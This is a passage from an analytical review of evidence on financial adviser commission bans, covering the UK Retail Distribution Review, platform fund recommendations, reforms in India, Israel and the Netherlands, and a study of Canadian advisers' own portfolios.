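Europe Economics concluded that the ban had reduced product bias. Sales of products that used to pay high commission had fallen, and sales of products that had paid little or none had risen. Investment bonds have sold less since the reform, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020).

Europe Economics saw step changes in sales around the date the rules began, and judged that platforms and other factors could not fully explain them. Platforms also affected which products people bought, but they were growing steadily throughout this period, so their effect should have been gradual. For example, if platforms alone were responsible, the bond's share of sales might slip from 30% to 28% to 26% in successive quarters, but we would not expect it to drop to 15% as soon as the rules began.

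This is reasonable evidence that the reform as a whole changed what advisers sold. It is weaker evidence that the commission ban caused the change, because the new qualification and disclosure rules took effect on the same day. Better training seems unlikely to have caused a sudden change, since advisers had been studying for the exam before the deadline. But some advisers left rather than take the exam, and they may have sold more bonds than those who stayed.

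The banks' departure could have had a similar effect. Suppose that banks and independent firms each make half of all sales, and that bonds are 60% of the banks' sales and 20% of the independents'. If the banks stop advising and their clients stop investing, bonds fall from 40% of all sales to 20%, even though no remaining adviser has changed their recommendations. Europe Economics dated much of the exit to before the deadline, so the exit would better explain a gradual decline than a sudden one.

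Advisers also had a reason to sell bonds in December 2012, while they could still take commission on them. A rush of such sales would make the drop in January look larger than the lasting change.

Even with these reservations, a sudden change in sales is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of persistent bias, in which most advisers keep recommending the old products. It does not distinguish correction from displacement, because bond sales would have fallen whether advisers switched to recommending plain funds or own-brand funds.

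The FCA drew a stronger conclusion than its consultants had, writing in its commentary on their report that recommendations were "no longer influenced by commission paid by product providers". Yet commission still made up 56% of advisory firms' revenue from retail investments in 2013, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' review of foreign reforms in *Consultation on the Option of Discontinuing Embedded Commissions* (2017). By 2015 the share was 31%, all of it from business that predated the ban. An adviser who told a client to sell an old investment would lose the trail commission on it. Figures for new sales cannot show how often advisers left clients in poor investments to keep that commission.

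### Cheaper products and dearer advice

Product charges fell by at least the amount that providers had been paying in commission, but much of this reduction only moved the adviser's fee from the product charge to a direct charge. For example, a client with £50,000 in a fund that charges 1.5% a year and passes 0.5% to the adviser pays £750 a year, of which the adviser gets £250. After the ban, the fund charges 1%, or £500, and the adviser charges the client directly. The client still pays £750 in total if the adviser charges 0.5%, and pays £875, more than before the ban, if the adviser charges 0.75%.

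Europe Economics found signs that the prices of some products had fallen by more than the old commission, partly because platforms and advisers bargained for cheaper versions and partly because providers launched simpler funds. It also found that advice had become more expensive, at least for some clients. According to the Canadian Securities Administrators' summary of the full report, one-off charges roughly matched the old initial commission, while ongoing charges at some firms and in some regions exceeded the old ongoing commission. Records from before the ban were too incomplete to show whether this was widespread. Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down.

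Later figures suggest that product prices fell for other reasons too. *The effect of RDR on fund fees* (Fitzpatrick, 2018) reports research by Morningstar, a fund data company, which found that fees on British equity funds had fallen since the reform by 28% for passive funds and 18% for actively managed ones. Passive funds had paid little or no commission before the ban, so its removal can hardly explain their larger fall. The ban may have contributed indirectly by making other funds compete with them on price. Fees might also have fallen without the ban, and a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot show whether they would have.

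Europe Economics wrote that it was too soon for a definitive evaluation. In January 2015, Oxera said the same of commission restrictions generally, and noted that the Dutch regulator planned to wait until 2017 to review its own.

### Reading the client files

The Financial Conduct Authority eventually tested advice directly in *The Assessing Suitability Review* (2017). Reviewers assessed 1,142 recommendations on pensions and investments from 656 firms chosen to represent the sector. They judged 93.1% suitable and 4.3% unsuitable, and the files for the other 2.5% held too little information to tell. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of suitable advice was probably between 91% and 95%.

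The unsuitable recommendations had two main faults. Some did not match the risk the client was willing or able to take. Others moved clients from products they already held into ones that cost more than they were worth to the client or meant giving up a valuable guarantee. Commission on new sales used to reward such switches, but advisers who charge a fee for each transaction can also profit from them.

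The FCA found that 93% of advice was suitable and credited this to firms' adoption of the RDR, reinforced by its own supervision. The files cannot support that claim, because all the advice dated from 2015 and there was none from before the ban to compare it with. A suitability rate of 70% in 2011 would have meant a large improvement, while a rate of 93% would have meant none. The 2020 evaluation still relied on the same files for its general figure on suitability.

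A suitability test also checks whether advice is good enough, without ranking the alternatives. In the three-product example, the own-brand fund C is worth 80 to the client and the plain fund A is worth 100. A reviewer might reasonably pass a recommendation of C and so miss the displacement. Restricted firms, which recommend from a limited range, did better than independent ones, with 97.0% of their advice suitable against 90.8%. That might reflect the limits of the test or the size of the firms, since some restricted firms are very large and larger firms scored better.

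Reviewers were much less happy with how firms explained their charges and services. Only 52.9% of cases met the disclosure rules in full. Nearly every firm gave some information about cost, but many quoted a wide range of charges, or an hourly rate with no estimate of the hours. The ban was supposed to make the price of advice visible, but many clients still found it hard to work out.

### The 2020 evaluation

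For its broader evaluation, published in December 2020, the FCA could compare two national surveys. Almost 13,000 adults took part in the first, mostly in early 2017, and over 16,000 in the second, which finished in February 2020. The FCA also surveyed 311 firms and commissioned 70 long interviews with consumers.

| Measure in the 2020 evaluation | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who took financial advice in the past year | 3.1 million (2017) | 4.1 million (2020) |
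| Clients highly satisfied with the advice (9 or 10 out of 10) | 48% (2017) | 56% (2020) |
| Clients who trust advisers to act in clients' best interests | 58% (2017) | 66% (2020) |
| New ombudsman cases against advisers | 2,197 (2016/17) | 1,635 (2019/20) |
| Commission as a share of firms' retail investment revenue | 56% (2013) | 16% (2019) |

All the earlier figures date from after the ban. They show that the market was growing and becoming more popular with its customers, but not whether it was better than the commission-funded market before the ban.

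Client satisfaction would be weak evidence even with an earlier baseline, because clients who cannot judge investments also find it hard to judge an adviser. Many clients the FCA's researchers interviewed did not know how much they were paying and judged the advice by how their investments had performed. Only 24% of advised clients in the survey strongly agreed that they had a good understanding of what advice costs. In a rising market, a cautious client whose adviser puts them in a risky fund may be delighted, while a client correctly advised to pay off a debt sees no investment gains. The second survey also ended just before the pandemic hit stock markets.

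One of the regulator's own tests of the reform used how long people kept their products, which doesn't rely on clients' opinions. The regulator expected better advice to reduce needless switching, so that people would keep products longer. In data from large insurers, the rate at which customers stopped paying for their policies hardly changed, which is weak evidence against a large improvement. But the data cover only some insurance products, and rules that gave people freer access to their pensions from 2015 distorted the pension figures.

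The FCA thought competition was not working well for consumers. Among services offering one-off advice, 38% charged exactly 3% of the portfolio. Their features were not noticeably different from those of services charging 2% or less, which would be at least £1,000 cheaper on a £100,000 portfolio. Ongoing charges, which came to supply most of firms' revenue, also bunched at a few round numbers. Fewer than a quarter of firms strongly agreed that competitive prices were key to winning and keeping clients, and most firms lost less than 5% of their regular clients to rivals each year.

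Europe Economics had seen early signs of this in 2014. According to the trade publication Professional Adviser, it found that clients choosing an adviser cared more about trust and reputation than about cost. The ban stopped providers from setting the price of advice, but it could not make clients compare prices.

### Did the ban price out small savers?

Opponents of commission bans argue that the bans leave people of modest means without advice. Advocis (2017), an association of Canadian financial advisers, warned that a similar ban in Canada "would cripple the ability of low- and middle-income consumers" to get advice. Its members' income was at stake, but independent critics had related concerns. In *The retail distribution review*, Ring (2016) accepted that the British reform had reduced commission bias and made advisers more professional, but concluded that it was failing to meet many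 consumers' needs.

The cost figures support the critics. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that taking on a new client and establishing their circumstances costs about £1,000. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client investing £10,000 pays £240, and a firm needs a client investing about £42,000 to recover its cost. Most people without an adviser who would consider paying for one expected to pay no more than £250. Commission used to hide this gap between what advice costs and what clients expect to pay. A 6% commission on £10,000 is £600, which a client might pay through product charges without noticing but would refuse to pay if billed directly.

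Firms turned towards richer clients. According to the Canadian Securities Administrators' summary of the Treasury and FCA's 2016 review of the advice market, the number of registered advisers fell by about 23% between 2011 and 2014. In an industry survey, the share of firms asking clients for a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from around 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. By the 2020 evaluation, the average advised customer had over £150,000 under advice, and 40% of the firms surveyed set a formal minimum for new customers.

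The FCA replied in 2014 that little of this amounted to a shortage. Europe Economics distinguished people who were not looking for advice, those who found it too expensive once they saw the price, and those whom firms turned away. It considered the last group small, because most advisers had room for more clients and other firms had probably taken on those who were turned away. The FCA added that someone with little to invest may be right to decide against advice at its true cost.

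Europe Economics also thought that contingent charging, which most firms had adopted, had limited the number of people put off by the price of advice. That makes the access figures less reassuring, because they depend partly on advisers still having a financial reason to recommend a transaction.

The Consumer Federation of America (2015) used these findings against opponents of a planned American rule on advisers' conflicts of interest. The opponents had warned that small American savers would suffer as British ones had, and the federation replied, "We should be so lucky." But Europe Economics had reported only two years after the ban, while firms were still raising their minimums.

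The FCA later pointed out that adviser numbers had grown from about 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019. That count starts in 2012, so it leaves out many of the advisers who left before the deadline and is consistent with the earlier fall of 23%. Most of those who left between 2011 and 2014 had worked for banks and building societies, where branch sales were becoming less profitable and past mis-selling had been expensive. Others left because of the new exam, so a ban on commission without the exam might have led fewer advisers to leave.

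Wealthier people were more likely to take advice, which a count of advisers does not show. In the 2020 survey, 38% of people with more than £250,000 to invest had taken advice in the past year, compared with 17% of everyone with over £10,000. About 8.4 million people with at least £10,000 had received no formal support. Most people who might have benefited from advice but had not taken it thought they did not need it, and about 15% said that difficulty finding or choosing an adviser had stopped them. In interviews, some people recalled that bank staff used to prompt them to think about their finances. Those prompts brought people to advisers who earned commission, so whether people were worse off without them depends on how good that advice was, which none of the reviews measured.

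The critics are probably right that small savers found it harder to get personal advice, but the evidence does not show how much of this the commission ban caused. The FCA said in 2020 that the remaining barriers did not come from specific RDR rules. It blamed uncertainty about where general guidance ends and regulated advice begins, which made firms reluctant to suggest anything to customers who had not paid for full advice. Some firms had tried selling simpler, one-off advice but stopped because few people wanted it. Automated services cost about 0.8% a year including the investments, compared with 1.9% for a conventional adviser, but only 1.3% of adults had used one in the past year. Confident investors who could have afforded a human adviser were the most likely to use them.

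## Fund data before and after limits on commission

The official reviews judged British advice mostly from sales totals, which do not show what anyone recommended or what the seller earned from it. Investment platforms left better records. Some publish "best buy" lists of funds their researchers expect to do well. The FCA collected old lists from the largest platforms and the confidential commission rates each fund had paid.

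Cookson and colleagues used these records to study three platforms from 2006 to 2015. Together, the three held more than half of the money that British investors kept on platforms without an adviser. On average, each platform offered 1,595 funds and recommended 111 of them.

Researchers can use these lists to observe recommendations directly instead of inferring them from what clients bought. The same three platforms appear before and after the ban, so other sellers cannot have replaced them. The platforms never meet their customers, so they cannot have recommended an expensive fund because of what they knew about a particular client. But researchers can use the lists only to detect product bias among funds, not to judge whether a client should have bought a fund at all.

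A fund recommended on the lists took in about £0.86 million a month more through the platform than it otherwise would have. Hargreaves Lansdown, the largest British platform, recommended the main fund of Woodford Investment Management, a firm that collapsed in 2019. About 300,000 of the platform's clients followed the recommendation and invested.

### Commission and the best-buy lists

Before the reform, fund managers typically paid these platforms a yearly commission of 0.5% to 0.75% of the investment. The rates were secret, and many investors did not know the payments existed. Between February and April 2014, the three platforms stopped taking commission on new investments and began charging customers directly, at the same rate for every fund.

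Cookson and colleagues looked at which funds each platform added to its recommended list or removed from it each month. They estimated how commission changed a fund's chances of being added or removed, holding constant its past returns, cost, size, age, volatility and independent ratings. Simply comparing commission on recommended and other funds would not prove much, because the recommended funds also had better past returns and lower costs.

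Before the ban, funds that paid platforms more commission were more likely to join the platforms' recommendation lists. A typical fund paid 0.60% a year, while the highest-paying 2% of funds typically paid 1.02%. That difference of 0.42 percentage points made a fund about 70% more likely to join a list in any given month, but made no clear difference to whether the platform later removed it. Among funds that paid the same commission, those that were cheaper for investors were more likely to join.

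If platforms had favoured high-commission funds for the money, that preference should have disappeared after the ban, whereas it should have continued if their researchers had come to believe in those funds. The funds that platforms added after the ban had previously paid significantly less commission than the ones they removed, which suggests that the preference disappeared.

This is evidence against persistent bias, at least among professional research teams. A platform's researchers may find it easier to change their minds than Chen and Gesche's laboratory subjects, because they review their list regularly, can see how each fund has performed, and share responsibility for past choices.

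### What happened to own-brand funds

The ban did not remove the conflict of interest over own-brand funds, because the platform's group still earned both charges on them. In the table below, the odds come from comparing own-brand funds with outside funds that were similar in other ways. The percentages are simple shares of all the funds on offer.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
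| Odds of an own-brand fund joining the list, relative to a similar outside fund | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| Odds of the platform removing it, relative to a similar outside fund | 1.2 times | 0.08 times |
| Share of own-brand funds on the list | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Share of outside funds on the list | 7.1% | 3.6% |

Before the ban, the differences in odds were small enough to be due to chance. After it, own-brand funds were clearly more likely to join the list and to stay on it. The size of this advantage is very uncertain because each platform offered only 28 own-brand funds on average. The estimate is 19, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 80. Even so, the change between the two periods is larger than chance would easily explain.

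The gap widened because platforms dropped outside funds and kept their own. This looks like displacement, as in the switch from B to C in the three-product example, but the share of own-brand funds that platforms recommended rose by only about one percentage point, while the share of outside funds on the lists fell by half.

Platforms shortened their lists from an average of 150 funds in 2008 to 103 in 2013 and 61 in 2015. The cuts began before the ban, so it cannot explain all of them, but it may explain which funds were removed. Before the ban, platforms were about as likely to remove an own-brand fund as a similar outside fund. Afterwards, they were much less likely to remove the own-brand fund. Cookson and colleagues suggest that outside funds became less attractive to recommend once they stopped paying commission.

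That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the platforms still earned their own charge when customers bought outside funds. Suppose a fund costs £150 a year on a £10,000 investment before the ban. After the ban, it costs £75 and the customer pays the platform another £40. The platform's group then earns the following amounts.

| Fund the customer buys | Before the ban | After the ban |
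|---|---|---|
| Own-brand fund | £150 | £115 |
| Outside fund that paid the highest commission | £102 | £40 |
| Typical outside fund | £60 | £40 |

Under the ban, the extra profit from an own-brand fund rises from £48 to £75 compared with the highest-paying outside fund, but falls from £90 to £75 compared with a typical one. On these figures, the ban gives platforms more reason to prefer their own funds over the outside funds that used to pay them most, but less reason to prefer them over typical outside funds.

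Own-brand funds also rose from 1.7% to 3.0% of the funds on offer on the platforms, and from 2.6% to 9.2% of recommendations. A typical recommendation list therefore probably contained more own-brand funds than before, even though each one's chance of being included had hardly changed. Platforms can also replace lost commission by adding own-brand funds to their range, though they may have planned to do so anyway.

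### How large the gap might become

Cookson and colleagues also calculated where the lists would end up if platforms kept adding and removing funds at the same rates. Let *a* be the chance that a fund off the list joins it in a given month, and *d* the chance that a fund on the list leaves. The share of funds on the list, *s*, stops changing when as many funds join as leave:

(1 − *s*) × *a* = *s* × *d*, which gives *s* = *a* / (*a* + *d*).

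For example, suppose 39 of 1,000 outside funds are on the list. If 2.7% of the listed funds leave each month and 0.11% of the others join, about one fund leaves and one joins, so the number on the list stays at 39.

Over the whole period from 2006 to 2015, the estimates for otherwise identical funds were:

- **Own-brand funds:** 0.0031 / (0.0031 + 0.0181) = 14.6%
- **Outside funds:** 0.0011 / (0.0011 + 0.0270) = 3.9%

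In the long run, platforms would therefore recommend own-brand funds at 3.7 times the rate of identical outside funds. Based only on the months after the ban, the long-run shares are 12.4% for own-brand funds and 0.39% for outside funds, a ratio of more than 30.

That last ratio probably exaggerates the bias. A platform that is shortening its list will remove many funds and add few for a while, then stop. The formula gives the share that would result if those rates continued indefinitely. If a platform temporarily removed outside funds at twice the usual rate and added them at half the usual rate, the formula would give a long-run share of 1.0% instead of 3.9%, even if the platform returned to its usual rates the next year. Cookson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may include such a temporary effect.

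Lists also change slowly. At the rates for the whole period, the share of outside funds recommended would take about two years to move halfway to its long-run level, and the data end less than two years after the platforms switched. After the ban, platforms recommended 11.9% of own-brand funds and 3.6% of outside funds. These observed shares are a safer guide to what happened, and they still show a large gap, although they do not adjust for differences between the funds.

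### Whether the own-brand funds were better

A platform might have good reasons to favour its own funds. Its researchers may know the managers personally, or value something that does not appear in data on returns and costs. To test this, Cookson and colleagues compared the lists with ratings from Morningstar, a fund data company. Its analysts also try to predict which funds will do well, and give the best ones a gold, silver or bronze rating. Their methods are similar to those of the platforms' researchers, but they have no reason to favour funds that belong to a platform or pay it commission.

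Morningstar's analysts did not tend to favour platforms' own-brand funds, either before or after the ban. They also showed no preference for funds that paid platforms more commission. If own-brand funds had merits that the data did not capture, the analysts should have tended to favour them too. Such merits are therefore an unlikely explanation for the platforms' choices, unless they were something that only a platform could know about its own funds.

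Inside knowledge of that kind should have led to better returns. In an earlier version of the study, which the FCA published in 2017, Cookson and colleagues found that recommended own-brand funds did no better than other funds of the same type on the same platform. Recommended funds as a whole beat funds of the same type by 0.60% a year. Favouritism therefore explains the own-brand recommendations better than inside knowledge does.

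The platforms' lists were useful mainly where they agreed with Morningstar. About 60% of recommended funds had one of Morningstar's top three ratings, compared with 14% of the rest. Over the whole period, funds that only the platforms recommended did no better than funds they left off their lists. Funds that Morningstar rated highly but the platforms did not recommend beat the rest by at least 0.7% a year. Own-brand funds made up 5.4% of the funds that only the platforms recommended, but 1.7% of comparable funds that the platforms did not recommend.

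### What investors noticed and what they gained

Investors reacted differently to the two kinds of bias. Before the ban, a recommendation brought a typical outside fund an extra £0.83 million a month through the platform. A fund with very high commission gained about £0.62 million, a difference that could be due to chance, while an own-brand fund gained only £0.18 million.

The likely reason is that investors can usually see when a platform is recommending its own fund, but could not see commission. In the terms of Inderst and Ottaviani's models, they seem to have been wary of own-brand recommendations but naive about commission. If so, the bias became less harmful when it moved from commission to own-brand funds, because fewer people acted on it. The 2017 version of the study gives weaker support for this. It found that investors discounted own-brand recommendations when the extra money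 was measured in pounds, but not when it was measured as a percentage of the fund.

Investing also became cheaper. For funds that the platforms sold both before and after the ban, the total yearly cost to new investors fell by 26 basis points, or 0.26% of the investment. The fall was larger across all the funds on offer, at 33 basis points, because platforms also replaced expensive funds with cheaper ones. The platforms gave up 18 of the 33 basis points and fund managers the other 15.

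These savings account for the new platform charge, so they don't come from moving the same fee to a different bill. Cookson and colleagues also found no sign that a long-term decline in charges or a shift to cheaper types of fund explained them. But there was no comparable group of British funds unaffected by the reform, so some of the reduction might have happened without the ban.

The platforms' recommendations also improved after the ban. Funds recommended by platforms but not by Morningstar then outperformed the funds that platforms left off their lists by about 0.8% a year. This result covers less than two years of returns, so a few good choices could have produced it.

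The lists became more useful even as platforms became more partial to their own funds. More than nine in ten recommendations were still for outside funds, and commission no longer influenced the choice among those, so the lists could improve overall even if their own-brand recommendations got worse.

### India: when brokers' pay comes from another fee

The British rules ended every commission that fund managers paid platforms on new investments. India's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, instead restricted particular fees that funds charged investors, so fund companies could still use other fees.

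The earlier of two Indian cases began in April 2006 and involved two types of fund. Open-end funds accept new money at any time. Closed-end funds accepted it only during an initial offer period, and usually turned into open-end funds after three years. Under the 2006 rules, open-end funds had to charge new investors an entry fee, which came out of the investment on the first day. Closed-end funds instead had to charge "initial issue expenses", which they could collect gradually.

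The charge was easy to miss because funds collected it gradually. Someone who put 100 rupees into a closed-end fund with a 6% charge lost 0.0055 rupees a day for three years. Changes in the value of the fund's investments would hide a loss that small, while a loss of 6 rupees on the first day would be obvious. These funds typically advertised that they had no entry fee, and their offer documents described the other charge only in the later pages.

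Anagol and Kim (2010), in *The Impact of Shrouded Fees*, counted how many closed-end funds companies launched under each set of rules.

| Period | Length | New closed-end funds |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2006 | 66 months | 2 |
| April 2006 to January 2008 | 22 months | 45 |
| After January 2008, when closed-end funds also had to use entry fees | 20 months | 0 |

The 45 funds raised $7.6 billion. They charged an average of 6%, compared with 1.75% for open-end funds, and their returns were slightly worse. Anagol and Kim estimate the cost to investors at about $500 million, although the difference in fees on $7.6 billion is about $320 million.

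Anagol and Kim calculate that knowingly paying more for the convenience of paying gradually would make sense only for an investor who discounted future money at about 244% a year. Companies could have launched closed-end funds with high entry fees after January 2008, but none did. They apparently expected that nobody would pay a 6% fee they could see.

This episode is evidence about fund companies more than about advisers. Anagol and Kim did not observe what brokers recommended, so their study cannot test whether brokers pushed clients into high-fee funds because the fees paid for their commission, as many people in the industry believed. It does show how quickly companies can design products around whichever fee is hardest to see.

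In August 2009, the regulator banned entry fees altogether. Funds had typically charged 2.25% and passed it to the broker as commission. The regulator wanted investors to pay brokers directly for advice. Fund companies argued that the ban reduced investment by discouraging brokers from selling funds.

*On the Impact of Regulating Commissions* (Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues, 2017) tested the companies' argument by comparing funds that had charged high entry fees, about 2.2% on average, with funds that had charged about 0.4%. If brokers had lost interest in selling the high-fee funds, those funds should have attracted less new money relative to the others, but they did not. Most estimates suggest they did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

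Total investment in Indian funds fell after the ban. But households were also putting less into shares, bonds and bank deposits at the time, and more into gold and property, so the ban was probably not the main cause. The comparison between the two groups of funds cannot rule out a smaller effect, because it would not show a decline that affected both equally. Such a decline could have occurred if some brokers had stopped selling funds altogether.

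Anagol and colleagues think the most plausible reason for the result is that brokers kept much of their commission. The ban stopped funds from charging an entry fee, but companies could still pay brokers out of yearly management fees, exit charges or entry fees they had already collected. At one company, the Unit Trust of India, the average upfront commission fell only from 2.06% to 1.82%, and the yearly payments that followed went up. A broker whose client stayed for two years earned about 3.2% of the investment in total, both before and after the ban.

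Those figures come from a few funds in two southern states, and wider estimates suggest a larger drop. *Distribution Fees and Mutual Fund Flows* (Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the same study, cited estimates that the average upfront commission fell from 1.78% in 2008 to 0.94% in early 2010. The draft called this a substantial decline and gave more weight to the possibility that brokers had never influenced investors as much as the companies claimed. Both explanations may be partly right. If many investors chose their own funds, lower entry costs would have attracted some of them and offset any drop in brokers' effort.

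Investors still saved money. Funds that had charged high entry fees raised their exit charges by about 0.3 percentage points relative to other funds, but this recovered only a small part of what they had lost. Their total fees fell by about 1.4 points relative to the others. This estimate uses less than a third of the data, because many funds did not publish all their fees. If it is right, fund companies were paying part of the brokers' commission out of their own profits.

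### Israel: a lower rate set by law

Israel's reform of May 2013 allows a cleaner comparison, between the actively managed share funds that bore most of the cut in commission and all other funds. Sokolinski found that fees and inflows in the two groups had followed similar paths before the reform. Immediately afterwards, fees on the active share funds fell by about as much as the commission.

In the earlier example of a fund that charged $2 on $100, the bank's share falls from 80 cents to 35. If the manager still keeps $1.20, the investor pays $1.55. Competition between fund managers seems to have prevented them from keeping the difference.

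Lower fees also attracted more investment. Monthly inflows to active share funds rose by 2.4% of their assets relative to other funds, compared with an average inflow of 4.3% a month before the reform. The effect was 35% larger in funds whose investors had been more sensitive to price. No other category of fund lost investment as a result, so the new money probably came from outside the fund industry, perhaps from bank deposits or individual shares.

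The banks had warned that the reform would cost them 120 million shekels in revenue. Sokolinski estimates that it instead increased their commission income by about 7%, because the growth of the funds more than made up for the lower rate. The banks probably did not achieve this by selling active share funds harder. Those funds still attracted more money even though the reform made their commission equal to that on mixed funds, and the advisers had little to gain from selling harder because their pay could not depend on sales.

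The Israeli results are therefore strong evidence about prices but weak evidence about advice. Investment in active share funds rose when those funds became less profitable for the banks, whereas it should have fallen if commission had determined what advisers recommended. It is also unclear whether the extra investment was good for clients. Active share funds charged an average of 2.38% a year between 2011 and 2015, while index funds charged 0.18% and paid banks no commission. A client who moved savings from a bank deposit into an active share fund paid less than they would have before the reform, but might have done better in an index fund.

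### The Netherlands: too many changes at once

The Dutch ban applied to all the products it covered from 1 January 2013, so researchers have few similar Dutch products to use as a comparison. Its wider reach would otherwise make it a useful test of whether sellers move to products outside a ban.

On the same day, the Dutch government limited tax relief on new mortgages to those that borrowers repay in regular instalments within 30 years. This made mortgages linked to savings or investment policies much less attractive. If advisers sold fewer of those policies in 2013, they may have been responding to the loss of commission, the loss of tax relief, or both, so the Dutch experience does not show how much a commission ban changes advice.

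### Why the results differ

The British, Indian and Israeli results make more sense once we add up everything a seller could earn from a sale. The figures below are for an investment of 100 units of the local currency.

| Sale | Seller's pay before | Seller's pay after | What could replace the lost pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside fund on a British platform | 0.60 a year | 0.40 a year | Fees on own-brand funds |
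| Unit Trust of India fund, held for two years | 3.2 in total | 3.2 in total | Commission from other fees |
| Active share fund at an Israeli bank | 0.80 a year | 0.35 a year | Little, because the law fixed the rate |

In India, brokers' pay changed more in name than in amount, at least at this company, so they had little reason to change their recommendations. In Britain and Israel, sellers were paid less for each sale, and investors got cheaper funds.

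A fall in pay does not remove bias, however, if the adviser still earns more on some funds than on others. An adviser who earns 0.10 on one fund and 0.20 on another has a financial reason to prefer the second, while an adviser who earns 0.40 on every fund has no such reason. British platforms lost their reason to favour high-commission funds because they now earned the same charge on every outside fund. This matches the model in which two providers pay equal commissions and their influence cancels out. The remaining favouritism was towards own-brand funds, which still earned the group more than outside funds did.

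The Israeli reform reduced the difference in pay between active share funds and index funds from 0.80 to 0.35. Banks still had a reason to want clients in active funds, but the advisers who spoke to those clients had much less reason to want this. To predict what advisers will recommend after a reform, a regulator therefore has to know how much more one product pays than another and whether the adviser receives any of the difference.

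## Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Differences in pay predict recommendations only if advisers respond to pay. An adviser who sincerely overrates an expensive fund, like the one in the three-product example who thought B was worth 120, will recommend it regardless of what it pays the adviser. Looking at what advisers buy with their own money is one way to find out how common such advisers are.

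*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) did this in Canada, where advisers still earned commission. Two firms that sell mutual funds supplied records from 1999 to 2013 on more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The records included the personal portfolios that 3,276 of the advisers held at their firm. These advisers could recommend any company's funds, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first.

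### What advisers bought for themselves

Advisers' own portfolios looked much like their clients'. Both groups chased returns, buying funds that had recently done well. Both kept nearly all their money in actively managed funds, whose managers try to beat the market instead of tracking it. The funds in advisers' portfolios charged an average of 2.44% a year, slightly more than the 2.35% their clients paid. Linnainmaa and colleagues give these further averages in a 2018 draft of the study.

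| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Past-year return of the funds they bought, ranked against all funds | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Share of investments in active funds | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Value of funds bought and sold in a year, relative to the portfolio | 32% | 40% |
| Yearly volatility from holding too narrow a range of investments | 7.3% | 8.1% |

After fees, clients and advisers both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive investments with similar risks. If those investments returned 8%, for example, both groups would have earned about 5%.

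Advisers influenced what their clients bought, rather than just attracting clients who already shared their habits, such as chasing returns. The researchers tested this by following clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. Most of these clients moved as a group to one new adviser at the same firm. Before the move, only about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap more than quadrupled.

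### From portfolios to beliefs

The argument that these advisers were sincere has four steps:

1. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund only for the commission knows that a cheaper one would suit the client better.
2. Such an adviser would buy the cheaper fund personally, since nobody gets rich by overcharging themselves.
3. The Canadian advisers bought the expensive funds.
4. Many of them therefore probably believed that the funds were worth the money.

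These advisers did collect commission on their own purchases, but it refunded only part of what the funds cost them. In the draft's most detailed model, advisers trailed passive investments by 3.66 percentage points a year before counting these payments and by 3.01 points after, so an adviser who cared only about money would have done better in an index fund.

The same kind of comparison can reveal a conflict of interest. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more.

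The Canadian data are limited to accounts at the adviser's own firm. These averaged C$112,100, and some advisers may have kept index funds elsewhere. That would not explain why they put this money into expensive funds, when more than half of Canada's 100 largest fund families offered a passive one. The finding is also convenient for the industry, which helped to pay for the research. Linnainmaa and colleagues disclose that five financial institutions provided data and C$55,000 in support to the university where Previtero then worked.

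### Were they putting on a show?

An adviser might accept a poor investment to be able to tell clients, "I own this fund myself." Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser showed it to them, which some advisers may have done.

If this were the main reason, advisers should have changed their portfolios once they had no clients to impress. More than 400 advisers in the sample stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. They still held 98.6% of it in active funds. The funds they bought were as expensive as before, relative to other funds of the same type. They chased returns a little less, with their average purchase falling from the 63rd percentile of past performance to the 58th. They also traded more, but if they had been trading to set an example, they would probably have traded less. These comparisons cover 168 to 420 people, depending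 on the measure.

Advisers' private choices were also worse than the ones they shared with clients. The funds that an adviser bought but no client held had higher fees, higher past returns and more avoidable risk. Linnainmaa and colleagues calculate that advisers would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. An adviser who bought bad funds only to show them to clients would have had no reason to buy even worse ones in private.

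Chen and Gesche attribute lasting bias to self-image. This explanation is harder to rule out, because a retired adviser who switches to index funds comes close to admitting that years of advice were wrong. But advisers could protect their self-image just by holding the same funds as their clients, so sincere belief better explains why they privately bought more expensive ones.

### Where the beliefs came from

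Commission may still explain why advisers hold these beliefs, because a firm that earns it could hire people who already believe in active funds and let them give honest but expensive advice. Linnainmaa and colleagues reply that the advisers in their sample were franchisees, whom the firms paid no salary and checked for little beyond their licences.

That answers the objection about hiring, but commissions can still influence which advisers stay, even if firms don't select them for their beliefs. The average adviser in the sample looked after C$6.2 million of clients' money. At a typical commission of 1% a year, this would bring in C$62,000, which the adviser would share with the firm. If index funds paid a quarter as much, an adviser who believed in them would bring in C$15,500 from the same clients, and would probably have to charge them directly or find another job. After some years, most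 of the remaining advisers would believe in active funds, although nobody had bribed or deceived them. People who think the market is easy to beat may also be more likely to become advisers, as Linnainmaa suggested in an interview on the Rational Reminder podcast (*Episode 278*).

Commission may instead have shaped what advisers believe, as it seems to have done in the experiments in *Bribing the Self*. The Canadian records allow a partial test because they show how some advisers invested as clients before they began advising. Their investment habits changed little when they became advisers. Among new advisers generally, return chasing, fees and diversification showed no trend over the first ten years of their careers.

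This is evidence against the idea that advisers learn bad habits from their own commission, but it is weaker evidence that commission played no part. The future advisers were already customers of these firms, and some may have worked there in other jobs. Their early portfolios may reflect what a commission-paid adviser had told them to buy. A better test would use people who had picked their own funds before joining the industry.

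The effect of a ban depends on where advisers' beliefs come from. If commissions determined who could make a living as an adviser, a ban would not change existing advisers' opinions, but it would let people with different opinions stay in business. Advice would then improve slowly, as the people in the profession changed.

### Mistakes that happen to pay

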